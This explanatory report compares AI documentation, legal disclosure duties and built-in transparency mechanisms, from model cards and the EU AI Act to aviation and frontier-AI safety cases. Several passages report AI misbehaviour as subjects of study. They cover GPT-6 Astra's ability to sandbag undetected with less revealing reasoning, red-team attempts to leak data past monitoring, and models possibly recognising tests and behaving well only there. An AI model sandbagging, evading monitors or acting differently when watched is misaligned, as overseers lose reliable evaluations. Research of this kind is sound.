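# How AI systems are made transparent: documentation, disclosure duties and built-in mechanisms compared

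## What documentation, disclosure duties and built-in mechanisms are

An AI system is transparent if people who did not build it can find out how it works and why it behaved as it did. Writers on AI ethics invoke transparency more than any other principle. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which it appeared in 73 of 84 sets of ethical guidelines. Users, regulators and courts can seldom examine a system themselves, so they depend on a description by its maker, on information that a law obliges someone to disclose, or on records that the system generates as it runs.

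Documentation is a description of a system by the people who made it or run it, such as a car's owner's manual. The manual's nearest AI counterpart is the model card, a published account of a model's uses, test results and limits. A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to give stated information to the public, a regulator or an affected person. In many countries, for example, a carmaker that discovers a safety defect must report it to a regulator. A built-in mechanism is any part of a system, or of the process around it, that produces information about the system without anyone deciding each time to report it. One example is a car's crash recorder, which engineers set up once to store figures such as speed and braking from the seconds around a collision.

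The instruments are often used together. A law can require a company to write a manual or install a recorder, and an investigator can make little use of a recorder without a document explaining its figures.

### Transparency as a testable property: IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001 is a voluntary standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body. It was called P7001 in draft and was published in March 2022, according to the AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*. It covers robots, vehicles and software such as chatbots. In the draft that Winfield and colleagues describe, transparency means that a stakeholder receives information either from the system itself or from the people who designed it. The information must be honest (neither false nor deceptive), "relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behavior", and presented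 in a form and at a level of detail that is meaningful to the recipient.

That last condition depends on who is asking, so the standard sets separate requirements for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The user of a care robot wants to predict what it will do next, while a bystander needs to know at least that it is a robot. Certifiers need the maker's evidence of testing and, at higher levels, the source code and the origin of the training data. Investigators need a record of events before the accident. Lawyers use what the other groups have, plus evidence of how the company manages quality and ethical risk.

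For each group the scale runs from 0, no transparency, to 5, the maximum achievable. The drafters set level 1 at what a well-designed product of the time would already offer and let the upper levels run ahead of current practice. In abbreviated form, the draft requirements for robots look like this for two of the groups:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
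| 1 | A manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that captures the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's movements |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that also includes high-level decisions |
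| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if …?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | No requirement | Tools from the designers for visualising the log |

Under the standard, users first get a document, and they get a mechanism only at level 3, where the machine itself generates an answer. Investigators first get a recorder, and each of their levels adds to the ones below it. The standard doesn't impose a disclosure duty, because companies can ignore it unless a law or contract requires them to follow it.

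Winfield and colleagues apply the scale to an imaginary robot teddy bear with a chatbot inside. Their risk assessment found that investigating an accident would be nearly impossible without an event log. With a log added, the toy reaches level 2 for investigators, levels 1 and 2 for users, and only level 1 for the general public. Reaching level 1 for a single group is enough to comply, so a claim of compliance alone would not show these differences.

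An assessor tests each level by checking whether the required feature is demonstrably present. Honesty is harder to test this way, because an assessor can confirm that a "why" function gives answers without learning whether they are true. In 2021 such a function was beyond the state of the art in robotics. Language models now produce such answers easily, and the difficulty is knowing whether to believe them.

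Some evidence also suggests that current transparency practices serve the people who build AI better than the people who use it. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on policy. Only 28% of the users said that current practices reflect their needs very well, against 53% of the builders and 49% of the policymakers. The researchers recruited partly online and partly through their own networks, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap between users and builders is wide.

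### Caused by the system, or about causes

The standard's phrase about causes is easy to misread because information can relate to causes in two ways. A system's workings can cause the information, as a room's heat causes a thermometer reading. The information can also describe the causes of a system's behaviour, as an engineer's report on a failure does. Either can be true without the other.

Data from the simple event recorders in driverless cars, for example, showed "only what went wrong, not why", according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. The car's motion produced the data, but the data did not explain the car's decisions. The engineer's report does address causes, but it records what the engineer believes about them.

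*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) uses an interventionist account of causal explanation. On this account, a factor explains an outcome if changing that factor, while leaving the other causes alone, goes along with a change in the outcome or its probability. For example, if a hiring algorithm rejects an applicant, and better references alone would have improved the applicant's chances, then the references help to explain the rejection. A system is transparent to a person, on this view, to the extent that the person is in a position to grasp such explanations, and an applicant who cannot grasp them does not know what to improve.

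Explanations that a system generates about itself can be wrong about its reasons, even though they seem to satisfy both senses at once. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) point out in *Bridging the Transparency Gap* that a self-driving car might justify stopping for a pedestrian as lawful and safe without explaining how its inputs led to that decision. Explanations that a separate method infers after the decision may also distort the causes.

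### From fact to reader

The three instruments differ in the links between a fact about a system and the person who learns of it:

- Documentation: fact → someone notices it → that person chooses to report it → text → reader.
- Disclosure duty: the same chain, with a legal penalty on the choice to stay silent or mislead.
- Built-in mechanism: fact → device or process → record → reader.

Documentation depends on someone noticing a fact and choosing to include it. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of a fact sheet that AI vendors fill in for public-sector buyers, cites interviews with people who write such documents. Technical limits and worries about competitors, legal exposure and reputation shape what they disclose voluntarily. A disclosure duty discourages companies from withholding what they know, but it can't bring out a fact that nobody at the company has noticed unless it also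 obliges the company to look. A built-in mechanism records a fact without anyone having to notice it or choose to include it, although someone still has to pass the record on.

These chains can be told apart by counterfactual dependence, that is, whether the record would have been different if the fact had been different. Philosophers worked on this idea to explain what is special about photographs. Cohen and Meskin, in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, summarise Kendall Walton's view that if your ancestor had been smiling rather than frowning, the photograph would have looked different, regardless of anyone's beliefs or intentions. A realistic painting may also depend on its subject, but through the painter. Cavedon-Taylor (2021), in *Arrangement and Timing*, recalls that Leland Stanford turned to the photographer Eadweard Muybridge to find out whether a galloping horse ever has all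 its hooves off the ground. An artist would have drawn what artists believed about horses, and those beliefs were in doubt.

Documentation can pass the test. A competent and candid engineer would have written a different manual if the brakes had been different. This dependence breaks when the engineer is mistaken or has a motive to keep quiet, and a reader usually cannot tell this from the text. Even an accurate manual can fail the test. Cohen and Meskin point out that a thermometer carries no information about a second room that happens to be at the same temperature, because the reading would stay the same if that room's temperature changed. Likewise, if a company copies a manual from last year's model, the manual may be right, but only by luck.

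People still shape what a built-in mechanism records. Cavedon-Taylor argues that the scene and the photographer both cause a photograph, but in different ways. The scene determines what the picture shows, while the photographer triggers it and may have arranged the scene beforehand. A crash recorder is more like a speed camera, which needs no photographer, but someone still chose what the recorder measures and what triggers it. Its record can reliably reflect the car's speed while leaving out facts that no sensor measures.

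### What an outsider can infer from silence

Dependence varies in degree, and the degree matters most when an outsider receives no report. Suppose there are 1,000 AI systems and one in ten has a serious defect. If no report has arrived about a given system, how likely is it to be defective?

If p is the share of systems with a defect, r is the share of defects that come to light, and f is the share of sound systems that set off a false alarm, then the chance that a system has a defect when there has been no report or alarm is p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]. The makers in this example never report a defect that does not exist, so f is zero except for the built-in mechanism.

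| Invented case | Silent systems | Defective among them | Chance of a defect given silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documentation: makers report 60% of defects | 940 | 40 | 4.3% |
| Disclosure duty: makers report 85% | 915 | 15 | 1.6% |
| Built-in mechanism: catches 95%, with 1% false alarms | 896 | 5 | 0.6% |

Of the 104 systems that set off the mechanism, 9 are false alarms, so an alarm indicates a defect with a probability of about 91%, whereas a maker's own admission always indicates one under these assumptions. The advantage in the last column also disappears if makers control the mechanism's output and release only 60% of the alarms. The chance that a system is defective when nothing is reported then rises to 4.6%, slightly worse than with plain documentation.

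All of this assumes that the outsider knows the rates, which is rarely true. If makers never reported defects, silence would leave the chance at the original 10%, and an outsider can't tell from one silent maker whether that is the case. A tester can measure a mechanism's rate by giving it known defects, but estimating how often people disclose defects requires an independent search for the ones they left out. The example also treats all defects alike. If fear of lawsuits makes people less likely to disclose the worst defects, silence is weaker evidence that those are absent.

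### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, uses all three instruments. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, from banned practices to uses with little or no risk (European Commission, *AI Act*). Its duties fall on providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and on deployers, who use it in their own work. Providers of high-risk systems must write technical documentation and report serious incidents. The Act also calls for automatic logging in high-risk systems and machine-readable marks in AI-generated content. The bans began to apply in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act and postponed the high-risk rules on the ground that technical standards and national authorities were running late. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the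 Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the transparency rules of Article 50 started on 2 August 2026, but content generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. The high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. High-risk systems already on the market at those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

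### The questions to put to every case

The same questions apply to an aircraft's safety file and an audit of hiring software. One is who produces the information, and whether a person chooses what gets recorded. Another is who has custody of the record, meaning the power to withhold, alter or delete it once it exists. The makers who released 60% of their alarms had custody, and withholding the rest cancelled the mechanism's whole advantage over plain documentation. Law can limit that power. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the AI Office, a supervisory body within the Commission, may order the operators it oversees to retain data and give it access to their systems.

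Verification means checking a statement about a system against evidence that its author does not control. A regulator who compares a company's report only with the company's own summary has not verified it. The last question is what happens if the information is missing or wrong. Gyevnar and colleagues observe that European law treats transparency as a means to other ends, above all accountability, so a gap in the record matters because it can stop people from, for example, contesting a decision or assigning blame for an accident. Whoever left the gap may also face consequences. An operator that gives the AI Office incomplete or misleading answers faces a fine, while someone who writes a voluntary document may face no penalty.

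## Model cards and system cards

Most of the documentation that AI companies publish descends from two proposals made in 2018. The first, *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018), adapted a practice from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a datasheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Machine learning had no such practice for datasets, although a flaw in the data can affect a whole system, just as a faulty capacitor can. Gebru and colleagues wrote questions for each stage of a dataset's life: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. The questions cover, for example, who paid for the dataset and whether the people in it consented and can withdraw. They are worded to discourage yes-or-no answers, and Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset creators to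 read them all before collecting any data.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a document of one or two pages to accompany a trained model. The proposal was partly a response to the experience of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student whose face went undetected by commercial recognition systems. Such errors had come to light only after release, when affected people complained. A model card therefore breaks test results down by group and by combinations of groups. To show why combinations matter, the paper cites a failed 1976 lawsuit over General Motors' hiring of Black women. The judges saw that the company hired women as secretaries and Black people for factory work, but missed that the women were white and the Black workers were men.

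The template has nine sections. One of the two worked examples is a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs:

| Section | What it asks for | Entry for the smile detector (abridged) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, licence, contact | Google and University of Toronto, 2018, version 1, a convolutional neural network |
| Intended use | Tasks, users, uses to avoid | Cartoon smiles and finding smiling photos; unsuitable for detecting emotion |
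| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance | Tested by age and gender; skin type matters too, but the dataset lacks labels for it |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, and why the developer chose them | Four error rates, including missed smiles and false smiles |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets and the reason for using them | Part of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos |
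| Training data | The same detail where possible, or at least the mix of groups | Another part of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and combination | When the model reports a smile on an older man, it is wrong unusually often |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, safeguards | The faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps | No results by race; only two gender categories |

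Anyone who has the model and CelebA can rerun these tests. The second example card, for a classifier of toxic comments, is less open because its training data are proprietary. Mitchell and colleagues accept such gaps. They concede that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself" and recommend outside audits alongside it. Gebru and colleagues likewise did not intend datasheets as proof of what a dataset contains.

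### From model card to system card

A general-purpose chatbot can do far more, and fail in more ways, than a single-task model such as a smile detector, and its behaviour also depends on the filters, instructions and tools around the model. System cards describe this whole system. According to tairc's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration uses the term for disclosures about entire AI systems, which often combine several models and other components. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, that run on the same model. Fable has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, which a description of the model alone would omit.

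Samadi's *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* lists system cards or similar documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Cohere. These documents have become much longer. Workroom Productions (2026) counted six pages of assessment in Anthropic's June 2024 card for Claude 3.5 and more than 200 in its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, including an analysis by a psychologist. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online comparison of 28 cards from nine companies, puts OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words.

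The extra pages mostly cover tests of risk and behaviour. A long card can include less about how a company built its model than the 2018 template called for. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the size, architecture, training data and training methods of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed, despite a lengthy system card.

### The card for GPT-6 Astra

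OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, opens with a change log and a seven-point safety overview, followed by sections on training, internal use and test results. Some of its statements are open to outside testing, and others rest on the company's word:

| Statement | Basis | What an outsider could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Astra reaches the "Critical" level of hacking ability: it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance | OpenAI's judgement against its own threshold | Hacking skill, in part, though safeguards on the public version get in the way |
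| It withstands 99.79% of attacks that hide instructions in web pages or other outside content, up from 96.23% for the previous model | OpenAI's automated attacker | Resistance to the outsider's own attacks, which may be easier or harder |
| It drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the previous model in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks | Tasks from inside OpenAI | Nothing without access to the tasks and the flags |
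| OpenAI encrypts saved copies of the model and monitors all its tool use | OpenAI's account | Nothing without an inspection |
| Its training data were "diverse" and filtered to reduce personal information | One sentence, with no list of sources | Almost nothing |

If the figures in the second row are right, the number of such attacks that succeed would fall from 377 to 21 in 10,000, a large improvement. OpenAI also had Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, run its own tests. Those tests are better evidence than an internal score, although OpenAI still reports the results in its own card.

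Outsiders cannot confirm many of the safety scores by testing the public product, because OpenAI ran those tests on the model without its production safeguards. When the product gives a safe answer, they cannot tell whether the model or a filter produced it. OpenAI also warns that its tests and grading change over time, and that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with newer ones unless the new card repeats them.

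OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning, which the company monitors for signs of misbehaviour, reveals less than its predecessor's. When testers told the model to underperform on purpose, it could do so without being caught. This may be the most believable passage in the card, because a company has little to gain from inventing an unflattering finding. But the finding also weakens the card's favourable results, which depend on the model behaving in tests as it does elsewhere. OpenAI says the model evaded detection largely because the company had instructed it to. Six days after release, OpenAI nevertheless expanded the card's warning that a lack of observed failures does not show the model is reliable in every setting.

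### Late, missing and altered cards

Companies have also decided which releases get a card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In the meantime, a Google executive told the news site TechCrunch that the company considered the release experimental. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, and a spokesperson said it would not get one because it was not a frontier model. Both companies relied on categories that they applied themselves. California's frontier AI law has since made some reports at release mandatory.

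A company can revise a system card after publishing it. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a card describing new safeguards that made the model less effective at helping to develop rival frontier models. A reader in Hacker News' *System Card* discussion quoted the original card as saying that these safeguards, unlike those for biology or cybersecurity, "will not be visible to the user". Two days later Anthropic revised the card. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 notes that the earlier version described the initial safeguards. According to the rest of the entry, reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*, an online copy of the card, the new text describes a safeguard that switches the user to one of Anthropic's Opus models, and Anthropic removed a footnote about the earlier arrangement.

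This episode shows both a strength and a weakness of documentation. The card disclosed something that users would not have learned from the product, since anyone who received a quietly weakened answer would have had no good way of discovering why. But Anthropic could rewrite the passage at will. Readers can trace the change because the company kept a changelog and somebody had copied the original.

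OpenAI's change log for Astra has six entries from September 2026. In one, dated 22 September, the company corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, after finding that it had misconfigured the evaluation. The card had shown the wrong scores for 19 days. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to update their cards, and a dated correction is far better than a silent one. But OpenAI itself found the error and chose to report it.

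### What most cards contain

Frontier cards are exceptional documents. For a picture of ordinary practice in the early years, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. It held 74,970 models on 1 October 2022, of which 32,111, or 43%, had a card. These accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so the models people actually used mostly had one. The researchers then searched the cards by keyword for the standard sections:

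| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

A keyword search shows only that a section exists. An automatic classification found that just 27% of the filled-in limitations sections discussed the model's own limitations. Roughly one card in twenty therefore included such a discussion.

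Environmental sections were the rarest part of the cards, but they became more common over time, largely because of a built-in mechanism. Software that builds models had generated about 85% of them by inserting a standard text on carbon emissions into the card. Training sections also became more common, while the share of cards with the other sections declined.

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which one of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had only a sparse card or none. The team tracked weekly downloads of these models, and of 92 similar models it left alone, in the three weeks before and after the change. Downloads of the first batch of 26 models rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group, though the researchers suspect that the Thanksgiving holiday masked an effect. Downloads of the second batch of 16 rose by 29% (95%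 confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the comparison group. This is only weak evidence that cards attract users, because there were few models and the two batches gave very different results. The researchers did not measure whether anyone used a model more sensibly after reading its card.

### Scoring the companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) checked 13 companies against 100 indicators, of which 34 concern the resources that went into a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use and effects. Two team members independently scored every item and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond with corrections or new disclosures, which raised the average score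 by almost ten points.

The final average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about computing power and training data. Californian and EU law now require summaries of training data. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions used to test its models. Without that figure, a reader of a card can't tell whether a high test score reflects ability or prior exposure to the answers.

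The average in 2024 was 58, and the team announced the new result under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025). But the two editions also differed in other ways. Only 9 indicators stayed the same, while 36 were adapted and 55 were new. The project's page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025), says the team set stricter standards for several indicators. Only 7 companies submitted reports, down from 14 the year before, so the researchers had to search for information on the other 6 themselves. Four companies were new to the Index, including xAI and Midjourney. Without those two, the average would be about 45.5.

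So the 17-point drop does not measure a change in behaviour. Particular cases provide better evidence of decline. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Under the same new criteria, Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14 and Amazon's by 2. Some of that spread probably reflects differences in what the companies chose to disclose, although the new questions may have suited some companies better than others. As of early December 2026, the 2025 edition is the latest on the project's page.

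Results also depend heavily on what the scorer thinks a card is for. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined documents for five frontier models and 100 Hugging Face cards, and found 947 different section names. Usage information appeared under 97 of them. They then built an automated system that searches the web for a model's documentation and has three language models vote on whether it covers each topic in detail, only mentions it or omits it. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3.

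The Atlas puts xAI near the top, at about 80%, whereas the Index puts it joint last. The two projects assessed different Grok models and also weight topics differently. Safety tests and critical risks make up 45% of the Atlas score, while the Index gives a third of its points to data, computing power and other inputs, where xAI scored almost nothing. The Atlas still found large gaps in safety documentation, which across its 50 models earned only about a quarter of the available points for deceptive behaviour and 42% for child safety. Both projects score what companies have written without establishing whether it is true.

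### What writing a card is good for

Model cards take little work to write. The 42 in the Hugging Face experiment averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each. A frontier system card takes far more work, but much of that is testing, which a careful developer would want to do anyway.

A card can also record reasons and intentions, which no sensor does. The smile detector's card warns against using the detector to read emotions and explains that the people who labelled the photos judged visible expressions, not feelings. A complete log of the detector's outputs would not contain that warning. In October 2026, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly recommended that teams use datasheets to record why they filled in missing values as they did, so that the next user doesn't have to infer the reasons.

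The most ambitious claim is that writing a card changes how developers work. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets because they wanted creators to reflect on the questions and alter their plans. Mitchell and colleagues point to the toxicity classifier, whose first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Users noticed, and a later version did much better. A card at launch, with results for each term, might have exposed the problem sooner. This is plausible, since a developer who must fill in a table of results by group has to run the tests. But the argument rests on one example, and the Hugging Face experiment could not test it because somebody else wrote the cards after the models were finished. The claim also implies a drawback to automation, since software that fills in the carbon figures gives readers a number but doesn't prompt the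 developer to reflect.

### Annex IV of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes this kind of documentation a legal requirement for high-risk systems. Annex IV requires the provider to document the system's intended purpose, the design choices and the reasons and assumptions behind them, the expected accuracy, the foreseeable risks, the arrangements for human oversight and the plan for monitoring the system once it is in use. The section on data calls for "datasheets" that describe where the training data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them. Test reports must be dated and signed by the person responsible. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, fall under separate documentation rules.

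| | Voluntary card | Annex IV file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reader | Anyone | Authorities and, for some systems, an independent assessment body |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Before the system goes on the market, with updates afterwards |
| Custody | The company may edit or delete it | The provider must keep it available to authorities for ten years |
| Sanction | None specific to cards, though general law on misleading customers applies | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies |

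The public has no general right to read the file. This restriction makes fuller disclosure possible, because a provider can tell an authority bound by confidentiality about trade secrets that it would never publish in a public card. The authority may also demand access to the training and test data and, under stricter conditions, to the source code, so it can compare the provider's description with the system itself.

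Whether it will do so is uncertain. For most stand-alone high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to examine the file before launch. An authority may not read it until something has gone wrong. The duty is also untested because the high-risk rules do not apply yet.

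## Safety cases for the Nimrod aircraft and for frontier AI

An Annex IV file describes a system and gives its test results, but the reader still has to judge whether they show that the system is safe. In a safety case, the author argues that they do. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, a British guide, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given operating environment. A safety case is still documentation, and the people who write it usually want to conclude that the system is safe.

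Britain required safety cases for nuclear licensing from 1965 and for offshore oil from 1992, after an explosion and fires on the Piper Alpha platform had killed 167 people. It extended the requirement to military aircraft in September 2002. Regulators could not write detailed rules fast enough to keep up with new technology, so they asked operators to show why their activities were safe. Frontier AI changes even faster, which is much of the appeal of safety cases in that field.

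### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "this aircraft is safe to fly on patrol", and divides it into smaller claims, with an argument for why the smaller claims together establish the larger one. The division continues until evidence can directly support each claim.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, turns this into a diagram. Rectangles hold claims, called goals, and parallelograms hold strategies, which explain how a goal breaks down into smaller ones. Rounded boxes give the context in which a goal applies, and circles hold the evidence, called solutions. Arrows lead from each goal to whatever supports it. One of the manual's examples concerns the competence of aircrew. Shortened and put into GSN, it looks like this:

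| Element | Content | Attached to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal 1 | The aircrew are competent to perform their tasks | Top of the diagram |
| Context 1 | A list of those tasks | Goal 1 |
| Strategy 1 | Argue from training, recent practice and assessment | Goal 1 |
| Goal 2 | The aircrew are qualified | Strategy 1 |
| Goal 3 | They have flown enough recently | Strategy 1 |
| Goal 4 | Examiners assess them periodically | Strategy 1 |
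| Solution 1 | Course reports and instructors' certificates | Goal 2 |
| Solution 2 | Flying logbooks | Goal 3 |
| Solution 3 | Proof that supervisors check the logbooks every month | Goal 3 |
| Solution 4 | Records of the assessments | Goal 4 |

A critic can challenge any part of this argument. If the logbooks are out of date, Goal 3 loses its support and so does Goal 1, so the example also includes proof of the monthly checks. The top claim is less certain than the claims below it when it depends on all of them. If Goals 2, 3 and 4 are independent and each 95% likely to hold, the chance that all three hold is 86%.

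### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Helmand, Afghanistan, and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. The fire started in a compartment beside a fuel tank, where a pipe called the cross-feed duct carried hot air from the engines. The fuel that burned had most likely overflowed from a valve further forward during air-to-air refuelling and run back along the fuselage into the compartment.

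BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, did most of the work on the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005. A project team at the Ministry of Defence finished it, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The safety case cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry's findings, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. In its executive summary, available online as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of Nimrod XV230.

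The manual lists some of the errors. The last column below adds who could have corrected each one:

| According to the safety case | In reality | Who could have corrected it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment | The compartment had neither | Anyone who looked inside |
| The hot duct was in use only during engine start | It was routinely in use in flight, to supply extra air conditioning | Aircrew |
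| Insulation kept the surface of the ducting cooler | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition elsewhere | An engineer inspecting the aircraft |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 and once a fortnight by 2006 | Anyone with the maintenance records |

Simple arithmetic would have exposed the last error. At one leak per million flying hours, 30 leaks a year would require 30 million flying hours, or more than 3,000 aircraft in the air day and night. The safety case also missed the refuelling hazard, although fuel had escaped from the same valve before and got back into the fuselage.

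BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The risk of a fire from the cross-feed duct, numbered H73, was in both groups. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The ministry's team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed it off without reading any of them. The ministry's team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader later said they had graded such an explosion "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action. A hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the work was still in progress.

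Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a shared assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Those preparing the safety case thought they were documenting something everyone already knew. But even 30 years without such a fire would have been weak evidence. If the fleet had faced a 5% risk of one each year, it would still have had about a one-in-five chance of going 30 years without one. The aircraft had also changed, because BAE's predecessor company did not fit the permanent refuelling equipment until about 1989.

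In the terms used earlier, the safety case lacked counterfactual dependence on the aircraft. It wrongly credited the compartment with fire suppression, so its conclusion would have been the same whether or not the compartment had any.

An inspection by someone from RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, would have exposed the error. An engineer with the entry for H73 could have opened the compartment on a parked aircraft and found defective insulation and no fire suppression. Any experienced crew could have added that the duct was hot in flight. BAE Systems controlled neither source of evidence. But nobody at Kinloss helped draw up the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. Full access to it was possible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site. QinetiQ was independent of BAE Systems but hadn't read the reports, so its signature increased confidence in the safety case without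 providing any evidence for it.

Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed forces keep using safety cases but write them in-house, keep them short, and give a major role to the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", so that authors would start by looking for dangers instead of assuming safety.

### From aircraft to frontier AI

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) credits three groups of researchers, led by Buhl, Hilton and Habli, with helping to bring safety cases to AI from nuclear power and similar industries. Researchers have also published partly completed arguments for developers to adapt, including a 2024 template by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues for arguing that a model is not capable enough to do serious harm through hacking. The developer lists the ways an attacker might use the model, derives tasks from them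 and shows that the model fails those tasks. Developers can no longer make this argument for the strongest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, whose hacking ability OpenAI itself rates as "Critical".

Korbak, Clymer and colleagues sketched an alternative in 2025 for models that are capable of harm and might attempt it. A red team, meaning testers who play the attacker, makes a model try to leak data past the developer's monitoring. If the monitoring stops the red team, the developer argues that it would also stop the real model. The argument holds only if the red team is at least as good at evading the monitoring as the model would be.

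Developers have since written arguments of this kind about real models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the chance that models deployed in the summer of 2025 would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and judged it "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic followed this with a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and a broader risk report in February 2026, and a second broad report in August.

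### One claim in Anthropic's August report

The part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August that deals with misalignment, or models pursuing aims their developer did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims. Claim 3 can be followed from the conclusion down to the evidence:

- The conclusion is that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low.
- Claim 3 supports it: the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is present across situations and that nobody has noticed.
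- Four sub-claims support Claim 3. They concern experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the way Anthropic trained these particular models, and the results of its alignment assessment.
- At the bottom of the fourth sub-claim is the alignment assessment itself, in which Anthropic looks for signs of misaligned behaviour.

None of the sub-claims is stronger than "unlikely", and two are only "somewhat unlikely", yet together they are supposed to make hidden misalignment "very unlikely". That is reasonable if the sub-claims are largely independent. But if models can recognise tests and behave well in them, the current assessment and the reassuring experience with earlier models could both be wrong for the same reason.

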